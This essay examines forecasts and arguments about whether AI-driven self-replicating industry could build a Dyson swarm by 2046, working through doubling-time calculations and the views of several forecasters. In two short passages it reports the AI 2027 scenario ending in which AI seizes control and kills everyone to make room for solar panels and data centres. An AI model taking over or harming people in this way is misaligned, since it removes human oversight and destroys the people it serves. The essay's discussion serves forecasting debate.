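# Could advanced AI build planetary or stellar-scale structures within twenty years? The arguments, the forecasts and the bets

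## What counts as megascale engineering, and how far away it is

Megascale engineering means building or reshaping things the size of a planet or larger. Some writers use a lower threshold, a length of about 1,000 kilometres. Some canals and pipelines are longer than that, but nobody has built a planet-sized structure in space. The best-known proposal is the Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun that together capture a sizeable share of its output.

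Until recently, megascale engineering was discussed mainly in science fiction and by astronomers looking for alien civilisations. It now comes up in debates about AI because some forecasters think AI that can do research and run factories without human help would make it possible in years or decades, rather than the millennia of older estimates. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, quotes one of these forecasters, Ajeya Cotra. She thinks that a year or two after superhuman AI agents start work, they will likely develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology".

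Whether a Dyson swarm could exist by the end of 2046, twenty years from December 2026, depends a lot on what counts as one. The things people call Dyson swarms differ in size by a factor of about twenty trillion.

### Dyson's proposal

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to find aliens who do not send radio signals. He reasoned that a civilisation using all of its star's light would still have to shed the heat, so astronomers could look for its infrared glow, at a wavelength of around 10 microns.

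Dyson used our solar system as a model to show that looking for such a civilisation was not absurd. Growth of 1% a year multiplies an industry by a trillion in about 3,000 years, which is very little time in the life of a star. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Spread around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, Jupiter's material would make a layer two to three metres thick, enough to live on and to hold the machinery. But he wrote, "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system".

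The 800-year figure applies to a habitat made from a whole giant planet, but recent designs use thin collectors that need far less material. The 3,000-year figure follows entirely from the 1% annual growth rate. An industry that doubled every year would grow by the same factor of a trillion in 40 years.

Dyson's paper described a "spherical shell", and many readers pictured a solid ball around the Sun. In reply to letters, he explained that a solid shell or ring would be "mechanically impossible" and that he had meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on independent orbits. The misreading persisted, and in a 2003 interview recounted in the Space.com article *'Dyson sphere' legacy*, he said he regretted having used the phrase "artificial biosphere".

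The astronomer Jason Wright (2020) explains in *Dyson Spheres* that a solid shell around the Sun fails because neither gravity nor sunlight holds it in place. If the Sun sits off-centre inside a uniform shell, the near side pulls harder per kilogram but the far side has more mass, and the two effects cancel exactly. With no net pull between shell and star, any small nudge makes the shell drift until it hits the Sun, unless engines keep correcting it. The Sun's light carries no net momentum, so a closed shell that catches all of it gets no push in any direction.

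The shell would also collapse under its own weight. A reader's note on the Fermat's Library copy of Dyson's paper gives the stress in a non-rotating shell as GMρ/2r, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, ρ the density of the material and r the shell's radius. The stress does not depend on thickness, so a thicker wall would not help. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the note puts the stress at about 2.4 × 10¹² newtons per square metre, while perfect chemical bonds could bear about 10¹¹. Even if the material were only as dense as water, the stress would be about four times that limit.

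Separate collectors avoid these problems because each one is in free fall around the Sun and has no weight to hold up. Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, adds that a swarm works from the first collector onwards, and its early output can be used to make more.

Swarms are vulnerable to collisions between their collectors. *Megastructures* (2025), an article on the interstellar exploration website Centauri Dreams, describes how one collision could throw out hundreds of fast fragments, each able to destroy another collector, until the whole swarm is dust. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) mentions in an appendix that the collectors could be steered to avoid this, perhaps with solar sails. The steering would have to continue for as long as the swarm existed.

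### The Kardashev scale

People often state the size of megascale projects on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation uses about as much power as a planet supplies, a Type II as much as a star and a Type III as much as a galaxy. The Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev published the scale in 1964 in work on signals from alien civilisations.

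Type I has been defined in at least three ways. Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, found that Kardashev's original paper used it for a civilisation close to the Earth's level at the time, about 4 × 10¹² watts. Carl Sagan later put Type I at 10¹⁶ watts and spaced the types a factor of ten billion apart. Michio Kaku defined it as using all the sunlight that strikes the planet, which for the Earth is about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. It therefore passed Kardashev's Type I decades ago, but would have to use 500 times as much power to reach Sagan's and nearly 9,000 times as much to reach Kaku's. A forecast of "Type I by 2046" is close to useless unless it comes with a figure in watts.

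Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale allows decimals. A civilization's rating is K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is the power it uses in watts. On this scale, today's world rates 0.73.

### AI, industry and doubling

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can do. Definitions differ between forecasts, so a date for AGI means little without the definition used. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Epoch AI uses a level between the two, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasting group AI Futures Project calls this level "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI".

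All of these definitions describe thinking ability, but building large structures also takes physical work. That work would fall to automated industry, meaning mines, factories, power plants and robots that run and reproduce themselves without human labour. If robots can build more robots and factories, output can grow at an accelerating rate, which forecasters call an industrial explosion. Its speed is measured by doubling time, which is how long a quantity such as the number of robots or power capacity takes to double.

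The distance to a Dyson swarm is also easiest to measure in doublings of energy supply. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of 19 terawatts, rounded here to 20. Smith gives the Sun's output as 3.85 × 10²⁶ watts and the strength of sunlight at the Earth's distance as 1,369 watts per square metre. Multiplying the strength of sunlight by the area of the Earth's disc gives the total sunlight that reaches the planet. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target power to the 20-terawatt starting point.

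| Level of power | Watts | Kardashev rating (Sagan's version) | Doublings from today | Doubling time needed by end of 2046, starting now | The same, starting in eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use today | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.73 | 0 | – | – |
| 1,000 times today | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.03 | 10.0 | 24 months | 14 months |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.75 × 10¹⁷ | 1.12 | 13.1 | 18 months | 11 months |
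| A millionth of the Sun's output | 3.85 × 10²⁰ | 1.46 | 24.2 | 9.9 months | 6.0 months |
| 1% of the Sun's output | 3.85 × 10²⁴ | 1.86 | 37.5 | 6.4 months | 3.8 months |
| All of the Sun's output | 3.85 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 | 44.1 | 5.4 months | 3.3 months |

The inputs are rough, but this hardly changes the number of doublings. Starting from 19 terawatts instead of 20 adds less than a tenth of a doubling. A larger effect comes from counting raw sunlight in the solar rows. Panels that turn a fifth of it into electricity would have to intercept 5% of the Sun's light to deliver 1% of its output as usable power, which adds a bit over two doublings.

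World energy supply grew 1.7% in 2025, according to the Energy Institute, and at that rate it doubles every 41 years. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts growth in demand at 1.3%, or a doubling every 54 years. Over the past 75 years demand rose sixfold, doubling about every 29 years. Solar power grew much faster, by about 30% in 2025, a rate that doubles it in 32 months. For the whole energy system to reach 1% of the Sun's output by the end of 2046, its doubling time would have to stay at one-fifth of solar's 2025 figure for twenty years.

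Doubling every year would not be enough, because it would take about 37 years, until mid-2064. Whether any industry can double in months is a separate question. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* explains one limit on doubling speed, which is the time a power source needs to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

Most of the growth would also come near the end. Suppose industry doubled every 6.4 months and was exactly on course to capture 1% of the Sun's output in December 2046. In August 2041, with about three quarters of the time gone, it would be capturing about a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's output, and a sceptic could fairly point out that there was almost nothing to see. After reaching 1%, it would need only another three and a half years to capture all of it, if the material held out. The choice between 1% and 100% as the target therefore matters much less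 than the start date and the doubling time.

The 20-terawatt starting point covers the whole world economy, but most of the growth has to happen in space, where industry starts from almost nothing. Past the third row of the table, an industry on the Earth's surface would release more energy than the planet receives from the Sun. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) rates humanity's present space technology at about 0.14 on the Kardashev scale, or about 25 megawatts. From there, 1% of the Sun's output is 57 doublings away. A seed factory with one megawatt of power would need about 62 doublings, or one every 3.9 months for the full twenty years. Every thousandfold cut in the size of the seed adds ten doublings. The Earth's economy could shorten this by launching a larger seed, but it would first have to build the rockets and the factories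 to make their cargo.

### Four claims under one name

People who disagree about Dyson swarms are often talking about different claims. The weakest claim is that physics permits a swarm, which a sound design on paper is enough to support. Dyson's 1960 paper claimed only this. Engineers call this kind of work exploratory engineering. It uses known physics to work out whether a future machine could be built, but doesn't predict when it will be. Epoch AI also distinguishes showing that a plausible pathway exists from giving a date.

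A stronger claim is that an AI could do it, meaning that some system could design the swarm and run the project if it had the resources. This could be true even if nobody ever handed over the resources or governments forbade the work. Cotra's sentence makes roughly this claim, since she is talking about developing technologies and gives no date by which a structure would capture any energy.

A third claim is that construction has begun. One purpose-built collector in orbit or one mine on Mercury might satisfy it, decades before the swarm affected anyone's energy supply.

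The last is that a swarm is capturing a stated share of the Sun's light, and the share has to be part of the claim. Smith proposes a "Dyson swarm" of 5.5 billion satellites around Mars, which he thinks could cover the Earth's 2019 power consumption within fifty years of the start of construction. It would capture about five parts in a hundred trillion of the Sun's output, some 200 billion times less than 1%. Counted in doublings of today's energy use, it is at zero. If a swarm that size were built, someone who had predicted "a Dyson swarm by 2046" without stating a share could claim to be right.

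### The stages of the twenty-year claim

Epoch AI divides the fast scenario into two claims. The first is that AI gets very good very quickly once it automates AI research, and the second is that a large number of such AIs can then build extraordinary technology within a couple of years. Epoch AI finds the first claim quite plausible and complains that almost nobody has worked on the second. For a Dyson swarm, the second claim should be divided further, because inventing the technology, multiplying the machines and assembling the swarm take different amounts of time for different reasons.

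So the claim has four stages. Capable AI arrives. Designs and first factories follow. Industry multiplies. The structure itself goes up. Let a, b and c be the years that the first, second and fourth stages take. Industry then has 20 − a − b − c years for its 37.5 doublings, and the longest doubling time that still meets the deadline is

12 × (20 − a − b − c) / 37.5 months.

If AI arrives in five years and the first working factories take three more, with no time set aside for final assembly, the permitted doubling time is 3.8 months, as in the last column of the table. If AI takes ten years and the factories five, it is 1.6 months. Each year spent on anything other than multiplying shortens the permitted doubling time by about ten days. Over an eight-year wait, ordinary economic growth of 1.7% a year adds only a fifth of one doubling.

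The second stage could be slow because of the travel time to Mercury. BepiColombo, a European and Japanese probe launched in 2018, took a route to the planet that Smith says is seven years long. A seed factory travelling at the same pace would spend about a third of the twenty years in transit, though a richer industry could presumably build faster rockets.

The stages overlap. Robot factories may start multiplying before AI matches the best human experts, and the swarm's early collectors can power the industry that makes later ones. This overlap leaves more slack in the schedule, but the finish date is still most sensitive to the doubling time. A five-year delay in AI pushes the finish back by five years, while industry that doubles every eight months instead of the planned four pushes it back by twelve and a half years.

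## The case that it could happen within twenty years

The argument for a fast timeline rests on four linked claims. First, AI takes over AI research. Second, the resulting AI workforce makes decades of technological progress in a few years. Third, it uses that technology to build industry that copies itself. Fourth, because such industry grows exponentially, even a project the size of a star needs only a small initial investment.

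Most people who defend part of this chain of claims don't defend all of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI until 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, comes closest, and he has put dates on nearly every step. Others argue carefully for one or two of the claims and discuss space only in a sentence or a footnote.

### AI takes over AI research

The most detailed argument for the first claim comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while they estimate that AI effort is growing much faster. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would increase the number of AI workers that companies could run 25-fold a year.

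That matters little while AI can't do research on its own, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think it fairly likely that AI will match the best human researchers within a decade or two. Total research effort would then grow at something like the AI rate instead of 4%.

AI might also speed up its own improvement by writing better AI software. This loop keeps going only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but the second achieves only a 1.5-fold gain, the loop eventually stops. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a self-sustaining loop roughly even odds, but their argument doesn't depend on one. Their conservative case assumes no loop and training runs that have stopped growing, yet AI research effort still grows fivefold each year once it matches the human total, or about ten-million-fold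 over a decade.

Ajeya Cotra expects near-light-speed spacecraft or nanotechnology a year or two after superhuman AI agents start work. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she divides AI's takeover of research into three stages. AI reaches "adequacy" when research would continue, though slowly, without any humans. It reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would hurt research more than losing the humans, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would speed up the work, as it would in chess. Writing in 2026, she expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and wouldn't have been shocked to learn that it had already happened. Parity might take another couple of years and supremacy one more, which would put supremacy at about 2031.

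### Decades of technology in a few years

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model to estimate how much technological progress a given increase in research effort would produce. The model includes diminishing returns, because ideas get harder to find as a field advances and researchers working side by side duplicate each other's work. In this model, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. In their conservative case, research effort grows far more than that, enough for over 300 years' worth of progress.

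They accept that the model overstates AI's effect, because research also needs laboratories, pilot plants and experiments that can't be sped up. To allow for this, they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which even the conservative case easily exceeds. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

One of their replies to the laboratory problem doesn't apply to a Dyson swarm. They point out that overall progress is an average, so even if medicine and particle physics stalled completely, the world could still get a century's worth of progress from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation. That supports their claim about overall progress, but a swarm needs progress in mining, refining, robotics and spaceflight, and extra mathematics will not make up for a stall in those.

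Even if AI delivered a century of progress in a decade, the solar system could still look much as it does now. At the 2025 growth rate of 1.7%, world energy supply would take about 1,540 years to reach 1% of the Sun's output. If everything, including energy growth, went ten times faster, it would take 154 years, and at the conservative case's 300 years of progress per decade, it would take about 50. Meeting the twenty-year deadline would require a speed-up closer to a hundredfold, which would reduce the time to about 15 years. These figures are rough because energy growth is a crude stand-in for technological progress.

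Some writers assume a hundredfold speed-up. The essay *The future will be weirder than that* argues that superhuman AI running at 100 times human speed could develop molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating probes in "five years or so", because humans would manage it within 500. Cotra told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that there was a pretty good chance of 10,000 years' worth of progress by 2050, which would make the world as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow for much more than a century of progress in a decade, but the probability they defend is for one century's worth.

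### Industry that copies itself

Research alone is therefore not enough to build a swarm by 2046. The physical economy also has to grow far faster than it ever has, and the third claim is meant to show that it could.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note, describes how it might happen in three stages.

- **AI-directed human labour.** AI watches workers through phones or other sensors and tells them what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this doubles what the average worker produces, that better-run firms triple output, and that office workers moving into manual jobs double it again. They round the total to about tenfold.
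- **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots replace human hands. No single robot copies itself. Instead, a whole set of factories makes the parts for the machines that make the parts for more factories.
- **Nanotechnology.** Machines on an atomic scale build a very wide range of structures. Smaller things are faster to build, which is why bacteria multiply faster than larger organisms.

The first stage is a one-off gain, because people can only work so efficiently. The growth that matters for a swarm starts with the second stage. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that the number of machines hasn't already grown explosively because each extra machine needed people to run it, and there weren't enough people. Without that shortage, output can keep doubling until materials or energy run out.

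Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start later than the explosion in AI research and to go more slowly at first. Companies have far less data on physical tasks than on office work, and hardware takes time to copy. A firm can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it is trained, but even with a perfect design for a humanoid robot, it will need years to make the first few million.

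Davidson and MacAskill argue in the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason, the written note suggests, is that a software loop needs a constant supply of new ideas, each harder to find than the last, while a robot factory can build a second robot factory without any new ideas. Even if technology stopped improving, the number of robots would keep growing at a steady percentage rate.

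Growth would be too slow to meet the deadline, though, if it stayed at about one doubling a year, where Davidson and Hadshar think it might start. They expect doubling to get faster as robots become cheaper to make, eventually taking days or weeks. A swarm by 2046 depends on that acceleration, or on nanotechnology arriving early. The acceleration is the most important premise in the argument and has the least evidence, since nobody has yet seen a fully automated industry double.

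Davidson and Hadshar also consider only Earth, and the limit they discuss is the number of robots the planet can support. MacAskill and Moorhouse do mention that solar farms in space could capture over a billion times as much energy as large ones on Earth, but they give no date for this.

*AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote with colleagues in 2025, turns the same ideas into a story. In the version summarised in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, superintelligent AI creates a robot economy within months. It converts car factories, which already handle similar components, much as governments converted civilian factories to weapons production in wartime. Until the robots are good enough, AI could coach unskilled workers through their phones, as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage.

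In one of the scenario's endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres (Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, 2026). By 2035 its robots have turned trillions of tons of planetary material into rings of satellites around the Sun. The scenario's writers say that much of it is guesswork and that they aimed for plausibility.

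### "All it takes is a seed"

In 2022 a sceptic told Kokotajlo that building a Dyson swarm within eight years would require technology that broke the laws of physics and governments willing to spend a large share of GDP on it. Kokotajlo replied that it would break no known law of physics and wouldn't cost a large share of GDP, because with exponential growth "all it takes is a seed". He added that governments probably wouldn't have much say.

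After n doublings, the original factory makes up one part in 2ⁿ of the whole, or about a billionth after thirty doublings. Whoever starts the project pays only for that first factory, and the machines build the rest.

The Second Thoughts blog post *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* describes a scenario in which a company or country spends a trillion dollars in 2055 to land ten thousand robots and their equipment on Ceres, the largest asteroid. The number of robots doubles every year for ten years, then every six months for another ten. By 2075 there are ten trillion robots, and the initial spending works out to ten cents per robot.

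Even ten trillion robots would use far less power than a star produces. If each robot, with its share of the equipment, used 10 kilowatts, together they would use 10¹⁷ watts, a bit over half of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Getting from there to 1% of the Sun's output would take another 25 doublings, or about twelve and a half years at the later pace. Counting from 2075, that puts the swarm in the late 2080s.

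The seed argument is a good answer to the objection about cost, but a less good one to the question of whether anyone can build the seed. This first set of factories must be able to make all its own parts. If it can make everything except computer chips, for example, its growth depends on how many chips the Earth can send. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to help build the first advanced robots, which would make the start of the industrial explosion fairly gradual.

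Kokotajlo thinks that once the technology is mature, building a swarm might take less than a year, or a couple of years. He adapted his estimate from Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's analysis of the physics of dismantling a planet for material, which Epoch AI calls a striking example of exploratory engineering. As Kokotajlo remembered it, their plan took about 30 years to dismantle Mercury with machinery that doubled every five years. He reasoned that the job might take three years if the machinery doubled every six months, and six months if it doubled every month. This scaling works only if doubling time sets the pace. If removing heat or moving material takes a fixed amount of time, faster doubling won't shorten the schedule in proportion.

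### How Kokotajlo's dates have moved

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI that stopped at 2026. In late 2022 he explained that in his unfinished draft AI took over in 2027, and that the world would then probably reach "singularity/dysonswarms/etc." around 2028 or 2029. Asterisk went back over the story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

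He was saying where the story was heading, which is looser than a forecast for Dyson swarms, though people sometimes treat it as one. His median for advanced AI when he wrote it was around 2029, about when the swarms arrive in the story. He didn't say how large a swarm he had in mind.

By January 2025 he had given a clearer sequence, with AGI around 2027, superintelligence within a year of that, and a self-replicating robot economy within about three more years. He expected energy use to reach 1,000 times its current level around then or shortly afterwards. That increase would be only ten of the 37.5 doublings needed to reach 1% of the Sun's output.

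He was also uncertain about the starting date. In 2024 he updated an earlier list of year-by-year probabilities for AGI. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they give a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and about a 25% chance that it arrives after 2035 or never. In that last case, the rest of the chain would have at most eleven years.

In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had pushed their dates back. They now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Suppose the robot economy still begins three years after superintelligence and starts with today's energy supply. To reach 1% of the Sun's output by the end of 2046, that supply would have to double every 4.8 months if the robot economy began in 2031, as the older dates imply, or every 2.9 months if it began in 2037, as the revised dates imply.

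The forecast dates then moved earlier again. Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that AI coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo had assumed that, to automate coding, AI would need to succeed four times out of five at projects that take a person three years. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he cut the project length to one year. To his credit, he has changed his mind in both directions as evidence came in, but all of that evidence is about software and is little help in estimating how fast factories can copy themselves.

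### Who forecasts a swarm and who calls it possible

*The most important thing we'll ever do* argues that anyone who thought it "not implausible" that humans would develop space this century should now find it not implausible within two decades, since a century of progress might now take only a decade. This is reasonable, but it puts a date on a vague possibility. "Not implausible" could mean anything from 2% to 60%, and "develop space" could mean a few mines on the Moon.

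Second Thoughts states that the Ceres story is only an illustration. The blog's author calls a transformation on that scale entirely possible and thinks there is a strong case for AI powerful enough to bring it about within 50 years, but considers predictions of massive change in the next few years unrealistic. So someone can accept self-copying industry, exponential growth and the seed, and still not expect a swarm by 2046.

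In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that a self-sufficient AI population would more likely than not exist within ten years, and she thinks it might exist within five. By "self-sufficient" she means that the AIs would have enough robots, factories and power plants to keep making more of themselves if every human died. Such a population could grow until it reached hard physical limits, which she expects would involve colonising space, but she doesn't say when, and she doesn't forecast a swarm.

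She told 80,000 Hours that AI would probably beat the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. Within perhaps another year or two, AIs could be running the mines, factories and repairs they depend on. If that happened by the end of 2034, the new industry would start about eight years from now. As before, it would have to double every 3.8 months to meet the deadline.

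## The case that it will take much longer

Some people who expect a much longer wait doubt that capable AI will arrive, or spread through the economy, any time soon. Others accept that capable AI will arrive but think that mines, supply chains and governments will limit how fast anything gets built. Epoch AI is agnostic, because hardly anyone has studied how hard particular technologies are to build.

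The slow side has the easier job, because a long delay at any one stage is enough to miss the 2046 deadline.

### Three forecasters and a thousandfold rise in energy use

In 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, brought three forecasters together for a three-hour written conversation. They were Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI. Habryka asked them when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely, and when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy.

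| Forecaster | Median wait for 99% of remote jobs | Median year for 1,000 times the energy | Position in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2031 | AGI still in 2027 |
| Cotra | 13 years | Plotted on a graph, with no year in the text | Remote jobs substantially sooner |
| Erdil | 40 years | 2177 | Remote jobs 30 years away |

Erdil's date for a thousandfold rise in energy, 2177, was too late to fit on the graph, but even that date implies average growth of about 4.6% a year, compared with 1.7% in 2025. At the 2025 rate, the rise would take 410 years.

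Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed energy only briefly, although their medians were 146 years apart. Erdil began by saying he was sceptical of arguments with wild conclusions, especially a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 or 20 years. He found it hard to judge between the compelling stories that could be told for and against it. Kokotajlo thought that building models and arguing about them was a better guide to truth than how wild a conclusion seemed. He suggested they discuss remote jobs instead, Erdil agreed, and they never came back to energy.

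Kokotajlo and Cotra both used models that predict AI's abilities from the computing power available to train it. Erdil gave a 50% chance that such a model included most of the important factors. If he had been sure that it did, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra. But he saw no other clear route to AGI if the model was wrong, so he spread the other half of his forecast over a very long period. He gave a one-in-three chance that full automation would come more than 75 years after 2030, and a one-in-five chance that it would come more than 175 years after.

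In Erdil's median scenario, AI companies would keep scaling up for five to ten years and then run into supply limits. By 2033 a single AI company might earn $30 billion a year, and the industry would look much like today's tech industry. AI would be very good at some things and oddly bad at others. It would lose track of what it was doing in long pieces of work and struggle with tasks unlike those in its training. Even perfect digital copies of a productive human would need a few years, perhaps ten, to transform the economy, because people wouldn't start using them immediately.

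Cotra shared part of this worry. Human brains evolved for hunting on the savannah but can also run companies, and she saw nothing like that flexibility in AI. But she thought companies could train AI directly for AI research, much as evolution gave grizzly bears an instinct for catching salmon. She thought this would be enough to speed up the research. She gave a 25% chance to a future at least as fast as Kokotajlo's median and a 15% chance to one at least as slow as Erdil's.

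They also disagreed about how to correct for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even after you allow for the law. Erdil would multiply his estimate, while Kokotajlo would add about three years. Kokotajlo argued that the law applies to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, not to forecasts that extend a trend. People who extend a graph of computer speeds, for example, don't halve its slope because projects tend to run late.

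That is a decent defence of a forecast about AI, where there are trends to extend, but it doesn't help with a Dyson swarm. Fully automated industry doesn't exist yet, so it has no trend to extend, and the physical half of the forecast consists entirely of imagined steps. By Kokotajlo's own rule, that half needs the larger correction.

### How the 2023 views have held up

Erdil underestimated the pace of AI in his median future. He thought AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, but it reached that standard in under two, in July 2025. He also expected annual revenue to take ten years to reach $30 billion, but OpenAI passed that mark in less than three. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that the company's revenue was running at over $40 billion a year.

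In the replies below Habryka's dialogue, Erdil cut his estimate of the time until AI could do remote jobs from 40 years to 30 in early 2025. He didn't cut it more because he thought AI's ability to stay coherent and act independently over long tasks was still roughly on its old trend. Cotra shortened her forecast more. She had funded tests of AI on tasks that take experts up to a few hours, and AI was mastering them about twice as fast as she had expected. But she also said she had again overestimated how useful AI agents would be to anyone except programmers, which supports a slower forecast.

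The three had also written down in advance how their forecasts would change. Kokotajlo sketched a six-stage scenario ending in superintelligence in late 2026 and asked each of them for the probability of AGI by 2027 at each stage. At the start, he gave 50%, Cotra 20% and Erdil 6%. They would raise these to 90%, 75% and 30% if the world reached stage four, in which millions of people treat AI as a co-worker and it roughly doubles the productivity of researchers at AI companies.

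Kokotajlo later wrote, in a reply to the published dialogue, *AI Timelines*, that the world was roughly at stage four of his scenario, a few months behind schedule. If he is right, Erdil should, by Erdil's own numbers, have become much more open to early AGI. But Kokotajlo is judging his own scenario, and Erdil had already warned that the stages were too vague to tell whether they had been reached.

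Erdil has since left Epoch AI and co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts his median date for US economic growth exceeding 5% a year at around 2055 to 2060. In another podcast, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu give dates of 2045 or later and call a rapid explosion in AI research implausible. But they expect the economy to eventually double every year or two.

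So Erdil is sceptical only about when explosive growth will start. If energy use doubled at that pace from 2045, it would reach 1% of the Sun's output between 2082 and 2120. It would reach 1,000 times today's level by about 2065, so his median could stay at 2177 only if energy use lagged far behind economic output.

### Powerful AI that spreads slowly

AI's effects could come slowly even if AI becomes very capable. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that teams of AI agents can now work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. But they argue that after a new ability appears, someone has to build a product around it, firms have to change how they work, and regulators have to allow it. They think these steps, which they call speed limits, make rapid, widespread job losses unlikely.

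Their argument is about jobs, but it also applies to heavy industry. A mining company with a brilliant AI adviser would still have to buy the robots, redesign the mine and get the permits, and most of that delay would not be due to a lack of intelligence.

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with this part of the case, and Kapoor and Narayanan report his reasons: US economic growth is average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment is rising even in jobs that looked easy to automate. This is good evidence about AI up to 2026 but weaker evidence about the 2030s, because those who argue for short timelines don't expect the physical economy to grow rapidly until AI can run it without people.

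The argument also has a gap, which Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point to in a different context. They write that an attacker can do harm with AI without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. An AI that had seized control, as in the ending of *AI 2027* where AI kills everyone, would also bypass that process. A government that built new factories around AI from the start might partly bypass it. The speed limits apply most strongly where existing firms adopt AI one at a time, under existing law.

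### Mines, refineries and factories

In an early reply to *AI Timelines*, a commenter called Richard121 gave less than a 0.1% chance that energy use would rise a thousandfold in 10 to 20 years. By his figures, world energy use took 90 years to double after 1800, and later doublings took 50, 20, 18 and 40 years. A thousandfold rise in 20 years would require a doubling every two years. He added that a medium or large power plant takes five to ten years to build even without legal obstacles. He thought AGI might build more plants at once but doubted it could build each one much faster.

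Another commenter replied that this misses the reason for expecting fast growth. The commenter accepted that nothing resembling human industrial society will use 1,000 times as much energy in 20 years, but argued that a million superintelligent AIs directing an obedient country might design an economy that grows much faster. Richard121's history covers only industry that needed human workers, so it can neither rule out nor support industry that doesn't need them. Justifying a figure below 0.1% requires a further argument that such industry is nearly impossible or certain to come late.

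One reader argued that an AI can say exactly where the rare earths are, but has no hands to move the dirt, build the refinery or make the finished parts. A futuristic power plant would need new tools, which would need new factories, which would need tools of their own. In the meantime, he wrote, human workers would have to do the building, and former office staff would need training before they were much use on a construction site. He thought the first atomic bomb would still have taken about four years even if the Manhattan Project had started with a complete blueprint and a list of suppliers.

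That last figure must be too high. The US Army took charge of the real project in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, without a blueprint. But the example still supports the argument, because much of that time went into building huge plants to enrich uranium and produce plutonium, which would have been needed even with a blueprint. It also supports the other side a little, since a determined government created an entire industry in about three years with 1940s technology and human labour.

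Those who expect fast growth mainly answer that robots can do each of these jobs too. A reader asked Kokotajlo why, in that case, he left four years between AI that could do remote jobs and the thousandfold rise in energy. He replied that AI would probably become able to do nearly all jobs, including physical ones, within about a year, but that automating them would take longer. So he too expects the physical world to cause a delay, but only of a few years.

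Automation could supply the labor, but the work would still take time, and today's industry has to build the first automated refinery, with today's suppliers and building times. Automation also depends on machines learning skills that nobody has written down, such as how an experienced operator knows that a furnace is about to go wrong. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate this kind of tacit knowledge, among other subjects. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is nearly imminent, while Lee believes it might never happen.

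Experiments raise a similar problem. In *All of kokotajlod's Comments + Replies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo asked a critic whether a million superintelligent AIs could work out how to make self-copying nanomachines in a few years or less. The critic thought they couldn't do it in one year with Earth's resources, because building the laboratories alone could easily take longer. Kokotajlo replied that the critic seemed to accept that a galaxy full of such AIs could do it, so they disagreed only about how much computing and experimenting it required. The critic found the galaxy comparison misleading because it leaves out the work of first building everything on one planet.

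A few extra years of laboratory work wouldn't rule out a swarm by 2046, but a series of such delays would, as each new material or machine went through its own round of plants and tests.

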